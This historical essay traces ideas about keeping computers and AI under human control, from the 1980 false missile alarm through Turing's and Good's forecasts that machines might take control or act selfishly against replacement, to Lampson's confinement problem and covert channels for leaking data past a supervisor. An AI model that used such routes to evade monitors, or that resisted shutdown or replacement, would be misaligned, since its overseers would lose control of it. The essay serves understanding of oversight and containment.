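At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC personnel telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Meanwhile, the SAC duty controller ordered all alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's command centre received its own indications of submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there called a display conference and then a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

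Calling the second conference set off further preparations, including readying the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Air Force personnel gave three reasons:

1. The satellites and radars had not detected any missiles.
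2. The numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. Different command posts were seeing significantly different attacks.

The cause was a faulty chip in a device that prepared messages for transmission. GAO later put the chip's price at 46 cents. To check that its communication lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's officers could not see this because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

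Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault by running the system in the same configuration. SAC received new indications of attack at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June and again sent its crews to start their engines. The recent false alarm had not made the duty officers ignore this one, and their instructions did not allow them to.

Hart and Goldwater list the main changes that followed:

- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to check that the output matched the input.
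- NORAD's command post gained a display of what it was sending to the others.
- The line-checking message no longer looked like an attack warning.
- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

GAO adds that the NORAD commander now had to approve all outgoing warning messages. The Air Force had therefore responded to a machine's error by improving its equipment and requiring more human approval.

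### The case that operators were enough

The strongest evidence in favour of the operators is that they had good reasons for dismissing these alarms. In June 1980 they compared the processed warning with the sensors, with the pattern they expected and with one another's screens. At Thule they noticed that the predictions of impact were missing. A program could have made any of these checks if someone had thought of it in advance, but the operators could use whichever was available.

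The system also gave them independent evidence. The satellites detected heat and the radars detected solid objects, so the same natural event was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Suppose each kind of sensor falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years.

This protection disappears if both reports go through a single computer that falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. In June 1980 the officers at SAC could get around the faulty equipment because the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD's account of it. A person can check a computer much better when he has some information from another source.

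Finally, the early responses were reversible. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. Sending them to attack the Soviet Union would have taken many more steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders. The system allowed quick decisions when a mistake would do little harm, but required more people and more evidence for decisions with more serious consequences.

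### The case that they were not

In November 1962, David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, published an article in *Science* on the relationship between people and computers. It began with Wiener, who had warned of machines that would decide when to push the nuclear button. According to its subtitle, as quoted in History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship*, the value of computers depends on "very human human beings". Johnson and Kobler feared systems so fast that the people nominally making the decisions could not judge them.

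The SAC duty officer in June 1980 came close to this description. Before the incident, his instructions were to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. He gave the order to start the engines but had no real choice about it, so a relay could have done the same job. The new instruction to compare the data first gave him a decision to make, but it also used up some of the few minutes the crews had to escape, which is presumably why the old instruction left the comparison out.

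The officers' success with false alarms is also very weak evidence that they would have recognised a real attack, because none of the 147 possible threats they evaluated was one. An officer who dismissed every threat without looking would have been right every time, although the reasons the officers gave in June show that they did look.

Hart and Goldwater worried about this too. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided the data were false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. They also doubted that anyone could write checklists for every possible situation. An officer under extreme pressure needs a procedure worked out in advance, but a strange situation may require him to depart from it.

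Licklider had proposed dividing the work differently. People would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work that prepares for decisions. He wanted the two to work together closely enough to control complex situations "without inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". In air defence, people would then do much more than approve the computer's conclusions, because they would decide what counts as an attack before they had to judge whether one was happening.

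Operators can settle the goals and criteria at leisure, but they still have to evaluate each warning when it arrives. Working more closely with a computer could make that quicker. It would not help if the computer had the wrong data, unless the operators could also check the data another way.

### The defenders' reply

In answer to the fear of losing control, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on computers and high-speed communications, but "we are not controlled by them". Experienced people evaluated the data at every step, and only they could order a response. The senators thought that the whole system had worked properly in June, because the people in it had corrected the electronics, and that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war.

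GAO was less reassuring. It wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements do not strictly contradict the senators, since a crisis can begin well before anyone launches a missile. Soviet observers watching American bombers prepare for takeoff would not have known that a chip had failed in Colorado. But GAO did not explain how the crisis would have developed, and Hart and Goldwater gave a more detailed account of what had prevented a launch.

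The senators expected more false alerts and said that the country would have to rely on the collective judgement of the people running the system. They also recommended that the commanders who decided whether an attack was under way should not also decide how to respond. Nobody they spoke to disagreed, though they admitted that the question had received little or no formal study. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, which summarises the later testimony, false events were still occurring.

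Hart and Goldwater's defence depended on people having enough time to exercise that judgement. In June 1980 a few minutes were enough. But they also warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts soon after being detected, and the first missiles to appear on the SAC display on 3 June were submarine-launched.

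## What other contemporaries thought, from Turing to Weizenbaum

The officers who dismissed false missile warnings could compare the computer's output with other evidence. People's ability to check AI programs in the same way depended partly on how capable the programs became. In the 1950s and 1960s, some informed people expected machines to surpass humans within a few decades, while others thought the field was already close to its limit.

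Views about danger mostly followed from these forecasts. The main exceptions were the psychologist Ulric Neisser and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought a limited machine could do harm if people gave it the wrong job.

### Hostility to the field

Paul Armer, who ran the computer department at RAND, wrote a paper about hostility to AI in 1960, "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines". He treated intelligence as a continuum along which machines could advance. Some people said that machines must hit a ceiling, but Armer answered that even if a ceiling existed, there was no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus (1965) quoted this answer in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's attack on the field.

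People were uneasy about such machines before the field had a name. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, the cybernetics pioneer William Grey Walter wrote in 1948 that there was "something sinister" about the new mechanical monsters. By 1964, Burck found that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because its human overtones provoked emotional reactions they considered irrelevant.

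Burck dismissed unemployment, one of the three fears he described in *Fortune*, predicting that computers would help the American economy keep growing. He thought the other two were connected. If computers ever surpassed human brainpower, he argued, their judgements would be superior too, so there was no point worrying about people handing decisions over to them. This assumes that a more intelligent machine would judge by the criteria people care about. Wiener's bottle factory already showed that a machine can pursue the wrong purpose very effectively.

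### Machines that would outgrow their limits

In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast talks by five British computing pioneers on the Third Programme, an intellectual radio service that had drawn an estimated 90,000 listeners two years earlier. No recordings survive, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the arguments from the BBC's transcripts. The first three speakers each gave a different verdict on Ada Lovelace's statement that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

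Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, agreed with her and wanted to correct newspaper talk of electronic brains. A program could modify its own instructions as it ran, but he told listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking for itself. The programmer still had to work out every modification in advance, and the machine followed the instructions "literally and blindly".

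Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, said that a computer obeys its instructions in the same sense that a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. But he had reservations, because a program of moderate length could produce operations so complicated that even the person who wrote it could not predict their course.

Alan Turing rejected the usual interpretation of Lovelace. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, unless it has a fault. But he saw "no need to suppose" that people know what the consequences of their orders will be.

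All three men agreed that a working computer follows its program, so their disagreement was about how much the program's author can foresee. Wiener and Samuel later argued over the same question.

Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, also considered what would happen if a machine thought more intelligently than people. He said that even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. He added that the possibility of being superseded by pigs or rats posed a similar threat of danger and humiliation.

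IEEE Spectrum treats Turing's remark about turning off the power as a joke with a good deal of common sense in it. His comparison with pigs and rats does sound like a joke, but he went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer than the danger from those animals. He expected it within the next thousand years, if it came at all, and thought it could reasonably make people anxious.

The remark is one of the earliest mentions of shutdown as a way of controlling intelligent machines, but Turing was hardly endorsing it. He began with "even if", granting only for the sake of argument that the method might work. He argued that people would lose their standing as the most intelligent species whether or not they could turn the machines off. He also did not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment, and Wiener later raised the same difficulty about knowing when to stop a machine.

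Jones found one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Armstrong said the idea of a thinking machine did not scare him, but he disliked it because he considered it a misuse of words.

Turing went further in another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and thought they would probably soon outstrip people's "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

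Turing had in mind a machine with no fixed task. He proposed to educate it much as a teacher educates a child, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. Over time the machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had often accompanied one of the keys. A schoolmaster's anger, for example, might become enough of a warning that he no longer needed the pain key. A teacher could shape the machine's preferences but, as with the Perceptron, could not look them up in the program.

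I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes, took a more cheerful view of similar machines. Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith (1962) collected what they called partly-baked ideas in *The Scientist Speculates*, including an essay by Good on the social implications of AI. He recalled a cliché from early computing conferences, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do "except when it goes wrong". He thought the saying was becoming less convincing now that programs could play checkers and prove simple theorems.

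Good expected progress to come in stages:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought was probably the main problem.
2. Spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, then a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better".
3. Educate the machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

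He thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, and that human scientists might have to take a lesser role. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, but warned that he might be wrong.

Good noticed that a machine's interests might differ from those of its makers, because a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine that would replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. This would remove its reason to refuse, but would also give a selfish machine more power.

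Good wanted there to be eventually only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves, which could lead to world government. He did not explain how the United Nations would control the oracle. He supposed that people would tell ordinary robots what to do, while the main machines would probably do the robots' thinking. That arrangement would do very little to contain a main machine, because it could act anywhere it had a robot.

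He also expected overpopulation, because machines would help eliminate disease, and unemployment, because robots would be so efficient. He thought the machines would have to suggest policies to deal with the problems their existence created. Elsewhere in the anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed treating unemployment as a harder job than most and paying more for it, so that people would gladly give up half their income to have a job.

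Good returned to the subject in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by the campaign group PauseAI).

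Good's proviso makes better sense if the machine is docile at first but may not stay that way, because people could then ask how to control it while they could still act on the advice. Otherwise the proviso seems circular, since people would need a docile machine before they could learn how to keep one docile. But they would still have to judge the advice, and by Good's definition the machine would far surpass them in every intellectual activity, including finding flaws in a plan for controlling machines.

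Neither man suggested keeping machines to narrow tasks. Both described machines that were general by design, and Good looked forward to what these machines would do for science and medicine.

### Great capability, with people as its authors

Herbert Simon made the most famous forecasts of the period in a talk in November 1957. As Dreyfus quotes them, he predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
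- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

With three years left, Simon told Burck that he stood by the forecast. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted. But his chess prediction was not especially bold for its time. According to Dreyfus, a Soviet researcher who heard Simon's ten-year estimate called it conservative.

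Simon gave some thought to what such machines would mean for people. In the version he published with Newell in 1958, he said people would have to reconsider their role in a world where machines surpassed their intellectual power and speed. He hoped people's understanding of their own minds would advance even faster. This is close to Wiener's wish that understanding would keep up with performance, but Simon did not say what should happen if it didn't.

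Newell and Simon also expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain can do. As Burck describes it, the program's actions would depend on the goal somebody set and on its own assessment of its progress. People would therefore still set the goal, but the program would no longer be restricted to one subject or set of operations.

They imagined a very large program that several programmers had written independently over a long period. It could take in varied information, choose its next step according to what it found, and modify itself from experience. At some point, they suggested, its behaviour might become complex enough to produce "effective surprise", and people would have to call it creative or change their definition of creativity. They meant this as an achievement, but possibly nobody would understand the whole of such a program, and Samuel's assurance that people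 would stay in control depended on a programmer who understood how the program worked.

Marvin Minsky believed that the coming era would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". He told Burck that people might have a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if they worked hard, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it". He conceded that machines would become smarter than people in many ways only after very smart people had worked very long hours.

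The need for human effort explains why the machines would not appear by themselves, but it does not show that people could control them afterwards. A dam also takes many skilled people a long time to build, and it can still burst.

### Programs too weak to raise the question

Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of information retrieval, attacked AI research in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*. He argued that computers can only carry out formal procedures, and that nobody had shown that language translation or learning could be reduced to such procedures. He concluded that researchers were making claims about machines that did not exist.

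Dreyfus made a more detailed case four years later, in a paper for RAND. He found the same pattern throughout the field, early dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without producing a good translator. A program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes without using heuristics.

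He also examined a geometry proof that admirers had presented as a machine's discovery. It shows that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good had cited it in 1962 as an example of programs finding better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around AD 300. The proof was therefore not new to mathematics, but Good's claim was only about the programmers.

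Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause, which he illustrated with betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally something else is decisive, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Such possibilities are endless, so a computer would never finish if it examined them all, and would sometimes miss the one that mattered if it left some out. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this choice because they can keep countless facts at the edge of awareness without considering them one by one.

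He used this argument to sort intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Could a digital computer manage it, according to Dreyfus? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association, where context is irrelevant | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Informal activity, where context matters | Riddles, translation with understanding, most of daily life | No |
| Simple formal systems | Checkers, tic-tac-toe, elementary logic | Yes |
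| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near". He recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for example, the player would choose an interesting line of play and the machine would count out the alternatives. This resembles human approval, since a person makes the important choices. But Dreyfus proposed it because he thought the combination would perform better, and he did not discuss whether a machine on its own would be dangerous.

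If Dreyfus was right, nobody needed to restrict programs to formal tasks, because they could not do much else. That limit would be unusually dependable, because no designer could remove it by accident, but it would protect people only if his theory was correct.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, accused Dreyfus of getting most of his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one method as proof that a problem was unsolvable. He also said Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether one with a million times the capacity might do better. Papert mentioned, with evident pleasure, that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus.

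Papert's point about size has held up well. Digital computers have since moved far past the boundary Dreyfus drew, in chess, Go and translation. But many of the successful systems learn from very large numbers of examples instead of following the kind of explicit rules Dreyfus was criticising, so his doubts about those rules were more reasonable than his conclusion about digital computers.

Papert also objected to the comfort people took from Dreyfus. He sympathised with those who feared that technology threatened their culture and self-image, but he thought they had to face "the steady encroachment of the computer". He called it cowardice to fill humanities departments with philosophers who promised that computers could never advance further. He said robots like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction would bring grave social and psychological problems, but he did not discuss how to limit them.

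In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government's Science Research Council a similarly discouraging assessment. He divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought work on general-purpose robots had been deeply disappointing. He blamed this mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possibilities that had also held back GPS. The programs he considered successful depended on detailed human knowledge of a small subject.

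Lighthill favoured narrow programs because they worked. Like Taube and Dreyfus, he was advising people on which research was worth the effort, and their verdict that machines were weak is little help in deciding what to do if machines become strong.

### Narrowness as the danger

Dreyfus's imaginary betting program would lose money when it left out a decisive fact. Ulric Neisser had considered what happens when someone relies on such a program for a more important decision.

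In a 1963 article in *Science*, Neisser identified three features of human thought missing from every existing or proposed program. As Burck summarises them, human thought is part of a person's growth, it is inseparable from feelings, and it serves many motives at once, even when people believe they are concentrating on a single thing. A program works only on the problem somebody has assigned to it and takes nothing else into account. Neisser doubted that a programmer could supply the missing motives by adding another heuristic.

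This was why he trusted computers with technical work but not with social, military or moral decisions, where the criteria for success are "as subtle and as multiply motivated as human thinking itself". He said that if computers really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people.

A program by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT shows how hard this defect could be to notice. Clarkson studied how a bank's investment officer chose shares for clients' portfolios, and wrote a program that followed the same steps. According to Burck, in several tests it predicted the officer's choices with astonishing accuracy, down to the companies and the number of shares.

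Suppose a bank lets a program like Clarkson's make the decisions, and a client's only large holding is in her late husband's company. A bank officer would probably telephone her before selling it, but the program would sell if its rules called for it. Its record would be excellent in ordinary cases but no guide to this one. Dreyfus made a related point about investment programs, that the intelligence went into formulating the rules and applying them judiciously.

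Burck reported several replies to this kind of argument. An unnamed researcher said that computers could do many things, "including acting just as foolishly as any human being". Others saw no reason to give a machine human impediments when its great merit was to think accurately, without irrelevant emotions or immoral drives. This second reply is strong where human motives get in the way. A loan officer's prejudices, for example, are motives that a bank should leave out of a program. But somebody still has to decide which motives are prejudices and which are good reasons, and the program cannot do that by being single-minded.

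Burck objected to critics such as Johnson and Kobler, who feared that people would abdicate their judgement to computers. He thought that they were arguing from supposition and assuming that people would take the worst possible course. He took the warnings themselves as a sign that people would heed them. He also argued that using a computer forces people to state their problems more thoroughly, which makes it hard for them to overlook a program's shortcomings. That is plausible for the people who write the program, but a manager who receives only the answer has not had to work through the problem in this way.

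Joseph Weizenbaum came to the subject through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966 and which carried on typed conversations at MIT. It searched each sentence for keywords and picked the most important one. It then used a template to split the sentence into parts, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and fitted some of the parts into a stock reply. If a person typed something about their mother, the program might print a question about their family. If it found no keyword, it could print a neutral remark encouraging the person to continue, or return to something they had typed earlier.

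ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. The program understood nothing it printed, and he hoped that explaining how it worked would destroy the illusion that it did.

Many people responded to Weizenbaum's program ELIZA as if it understood them. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who had developed a similar program, suggested that a computer system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

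By the standards of the time, ELIZA was about as limited as a program could be. It rearranged text and could affect only what the computer printed. The effects that troubled Weizenbaum came from what people believed about the program, and neither restricting a program's task nor containing it addresses those beliefs.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should never give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He accepted that computers might sometimes reach the right legal or psychiatric decisions. But he thought they would always reach them on a basis that no person ought to accept, because understanding another person's troubles depends on having lived a human life. He especially objected to replacing people in roles that require respect, understanding or love. He also opposed applications that could have irreversible and partly unforeseeable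 side effects, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet.

He also warns in his book about large programs that many people have modified over the years. Eventually nobody understands them, and an organisation that depends on them can no longer find out what criteria it is applying or change them safely. Newell and Simon had imagined a program with a very similar history and hoped it would be creative.

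John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He thought it would be moral to use a program as a psychotherapist if it cured people, but added that computer science was not yet capable of this. Weizenbaum quoted McCarthy's earlier question about what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer, which McCarthy himself answered with "nothing".

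McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether a good result is enough to justify using a program. Suppose a program sentences offenders more consistently than judges do, and fewer of those offenders commit another crime. On McCarthy's view, that is a strong reason to use it. Weizenbaum would still refuse, because a person who loses his liberty is entitled to a decision from someone who can understand what that means. His position could leave patients without treatment where there are too few therapists, or leave defendants with a prejudiced judge. McCarthy's position requires a way to measure good results, and people do not agree on one in the cases that worried Neisser.

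Neisser's objection was also easier to overcome than Weizenbaum's, which no improvement in the program would answer. A program that somehow took account of all the relevant human motives would satisfy Neisser, although he did not expect to see one soon.

### How many thought task restriction was enough

None of these writers concluded that keeping AI programs to narrow tasks made them safe in general. Most did not consider the question when they wrote about the future of the field.

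| Author | What the author relied on or recommended | Was task restriction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Mentioned turning off the power, but expected machines to take control eventually | Not addressed |
| Good | A docile machine, and a single one under the United Nations | Not addressed |
| Simon and Newell | A better understanding of the human mind | Not addressed |
| Minsky | Offered forecasts and no method of control | Not addressed |
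| Taube, Dreyfus and Lighthill | Thought programs were too weak for the question to arise | Not addressed |
| Neisser | Keeping machines out of decisions that involve many human motives | Yes for technical work, no for moral or military decisions |
| Weizenbaum | Never assigning certain tasks to a computer | No, if the task itself is one of these |

By this count, eight of the ten people in the table never addressed the question. Their silence is poor evidence that they thought keeping programs to their assigned tasks was safe enough. Turing and Good discussed machines without a narrow task, and the three sceptics did not expect powerful machines.

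Neisser came closest to calling task restriction adequate. He accepted single-minded machines wherever success is easy to define, which would cover the Logic Theorist and Samuel's checkers program. But his approval depended on people using the machines only for that kind of work, and restricting a program to one task does not ensure this. A program that only recommends prison sentences is as narrow as one that plays checkers, but success in sentencing is harder to define.

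## Limiting what a program can reach: the confinement problem

Neisser and Weizenbaum worried about which jobs people gave to computers. From the late 1960s, computer security specialists worked on controlling what a running program could reach, whatever its job, because organisations had begun to share computers among people who did not trust one another.

### One machine, many users

A batch computer usually ran one job at a time. Its owner could protect secret data by locking the machine room, and by clearing the memory and removing the tapes before the next job. A resource-sharing computer held several programs in memory at once and switched quickly among them, so users at distant terminals hardly noticed one another. This made much better use of expensive equipment, but a locked room no longer separated one user's data from another's, so the operating system, which scheduled jobs and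 allotted memory, had to keep them separate.

Sharing also removed the accidental containment of early AI programs. On a shared machine, Samuel's checkers program might be in memory next to a list of secret documents. Its task would still be to play checkers, but a programming error or a dishonest programmer could make it read the list.

Willis Ware of RAND described the weaknesses of shared computers in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967). He found them in people, hardware, software and especially communications. In October 1967, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on the problem with Ware as chairman. Its work led to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), often called the Ware report, which the government kept confidential until 1975.

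The Defense Science Board task force concluded that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably secure if every user had a security clearance and the terminals and communication lines were physically protected, but not if some users had no clearance and worked at unprotected terminals. It also warned that software safeguards alone were not enough, because operating systems were too large to test under every possible set of conditions.

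The report ranked systems by how much they let a user do, and security became harder at each level.

| Type of system | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| File query | Choose from ready-made programs and supply values for them |
| Interpretive | Give instructions in a limited language, without directly controlling the machine |
| Compiler | Write and run programs in the languages supplied |
| Full programming | Also create new languages and add them to the system |

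A file-query system is a form of task restriction, although it restricts the person at the terminal. The ranking implies that this restriction makes a system easier to secure, but the task force expected even the simplest type of system to need security controls.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson, a member of the task force's technical panel, wrote a further study for the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It drew on officers' descriptions of the needs of ten commands, including NORAD and SAC. SAC was planning systems that would hold everything from unclassified to top secret data. Two other commands estimated that less than one per cent of their data would be classified, but protecting that fraction would mean protecting the whole system.

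Anderson's panel thought the main unsolved threat was the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who deliberately tries to defeat the controls. The operating systems of the day had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code could read or change anything in memory, so a single mistake could expose everything to such a user. Fixing the known mistakes did little about the underlying weakness. A failed attempt by a team of experts to break in did not prove much either, because they might have missed a route.

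The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program. Suppose a clerk's program tries to change a personnel file. The monitor identifies the clerk as the person the program is running for, looks up what the clerk may do with that file, and finds that he may read it but not write to it. It therefore refuses the change. Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that do this:

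- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it, including those the operating system makes on a user's behalf.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

The third condition matters because nobody could check a whole operating system. If one small part controls all access, people can check that part and worry much less about mistakes elsewhere. The twelve logic rules of the General Problem Solver (GPS) were also few enough to check, but they limited only GPS, whereas a reference monitor limits any program on the machine.

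In 1972 this was still a hypothesis. Anderson recommended a prototype, and expected that rebuilding the Air Force's existing operating systems would be too expensive or difficult.

Some Air Force systems let users run only a fixed set of programs, and those users felt they needed fewer security controls. Anderson agreed that such limits helped, but wrote that the threat was "reduced but unfortunately not eliminated". A dishonest user could still look for flaws in the commands he was allowed to give, or an accomplice might have built a hidden way in. Anderson's assessment comes close to directly answering whether task restriction is enough, although he was considering dishonest people rather than the behaviour of an AI program.

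### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor can stop a program from opening files it has no right to open. But a program often needs private data to do anything useful, and it might then pass the data on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto asked how to prevent this. His earlier work was one of the sources of Anderson's reference monitor.

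In Lampson's example, a program called the customer gives data to a program called the service, which belongs to someone else. A company might run its employees' wages through another firm's tax program. Even if the service can read nothing except the wages, it can harm the customer by calculating the tax wrongly or by sending the wages to the service's owner. Wrong results at least give the customer evidence for a claim, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, so he concentrated on leaks.

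He wanted rules that would prevent any program from leaking, even if some programs might stop working under them. He wrote that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs. Task restriction is much closer to an intrinsic property, because the designer builds it into the program's goal and operations.

Lampson began by requiring that the service keep nothing in memory from one call to the next. It would then be enough to forbid the service to call any other program. He called this total isolation and considered it quite impractical, because ordinary programs constantly depend on the supervisor, the central part of the operating system. He therefore proposed three less drastic rules:

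- Transitivity: if the service calls a program that the customer does not trust, the supervisor must confine that program too.
- Masking: the customer decides what the service may send out by any route that has to stay open.
- Enforcement: the supervisor makes sure that the service keeps to the customer's decision.

These rules are hard to meet because the supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To deserve that trust, the supervisor has to block every route for a leak, including what Lampson called covert channels, parts of the system that nobody designed for communication. He doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. His argument that a trustworthy supervisor was possible assumed that his examples covered the full range. Blocking covert channels could also slow the computer down. A customer who could tolerate some leakage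 might prefer a cheaper system that only limited the rate of leaks.

Lampson's supervisor had to block routes that people might not know about. A list of permitted operations like GPS's avoids this difficulty, because it excludes everything not on it.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer of MIT had also served on the technical panel of Ware's task force. His 1975 paper with Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job.

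Suppose a company uses one computer for its payroll, for backup copies and, after hours, for checkers. Under least privilege, the permissions might look like this:

| Program | Wage records | Payment instructions | Saved checkers games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Read | Write | None |
| Checkers | None | None | Read and write |
| Backup | Read | Read | Read |

The payroll program has no permission to write to the wage records, so even a serious error in it cannot alter anyone's recorded wage. It can still issue a wrong payment, since issuing payments is its job. The checkers program cannot reach the wage records at all. If someone replaces it with a different program without changing the permissions, the new program can reach only the saved games.

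The principle gives much less protection against the backup program. That program has to read everything, so a dishonest author could use it to learn every wage in the company. Removing its permission to write prevents it from changing the records, but preventing it from passing them on is Lampson's problem again. Saltzer and Schroeder defined confinement as letting a "borrowed program" access data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

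They also used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The company might, for example, require a manager to agree each time before the backup program reads the wage records.

### Protection against people

These researchers were trying to protect data from people. Lampson worried about the owner of the service, while Anderson worried about a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee who could write programs. Lampson's note does not mention AI, and the problem he describes does not require the service to be intelligent.

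The methods still apply to AI programs, because they do not depend on why a program misbehaves. Anderson preferred the term "malicious user" partly because it avoided futile arguments about a person's motives. A reference monitor can refuse access to a file without anyone knowing whether the request came from malice, a mistake or something the program learned. Permissions like those in the table would have kept Samuel's program away from the wages just as well if he had given piece advantage the wrong sign, though they would not have improved its play.

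Task restriction works only if the designer has set the right task and the code performs it. Containment does not require people to trust the program, but they do have to trust the monitor or supervisor and choose the permissions well. Even well-chosen permissions would not have protected the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, because the program would still have needed permission to make bottles.

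A program might also be better than its designers at finding routes they have overlooked. Anderson and Lampson expected clever opponents, but human ones, about as capable as the designers of the defences.

### Can a procedure predict harm?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containing a machine far more intelligent than people is impossible in principle. They used a result from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. In a version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, they claimed that "total containment" is impossible, whereas the 2016 abstract referred only to "such containment".

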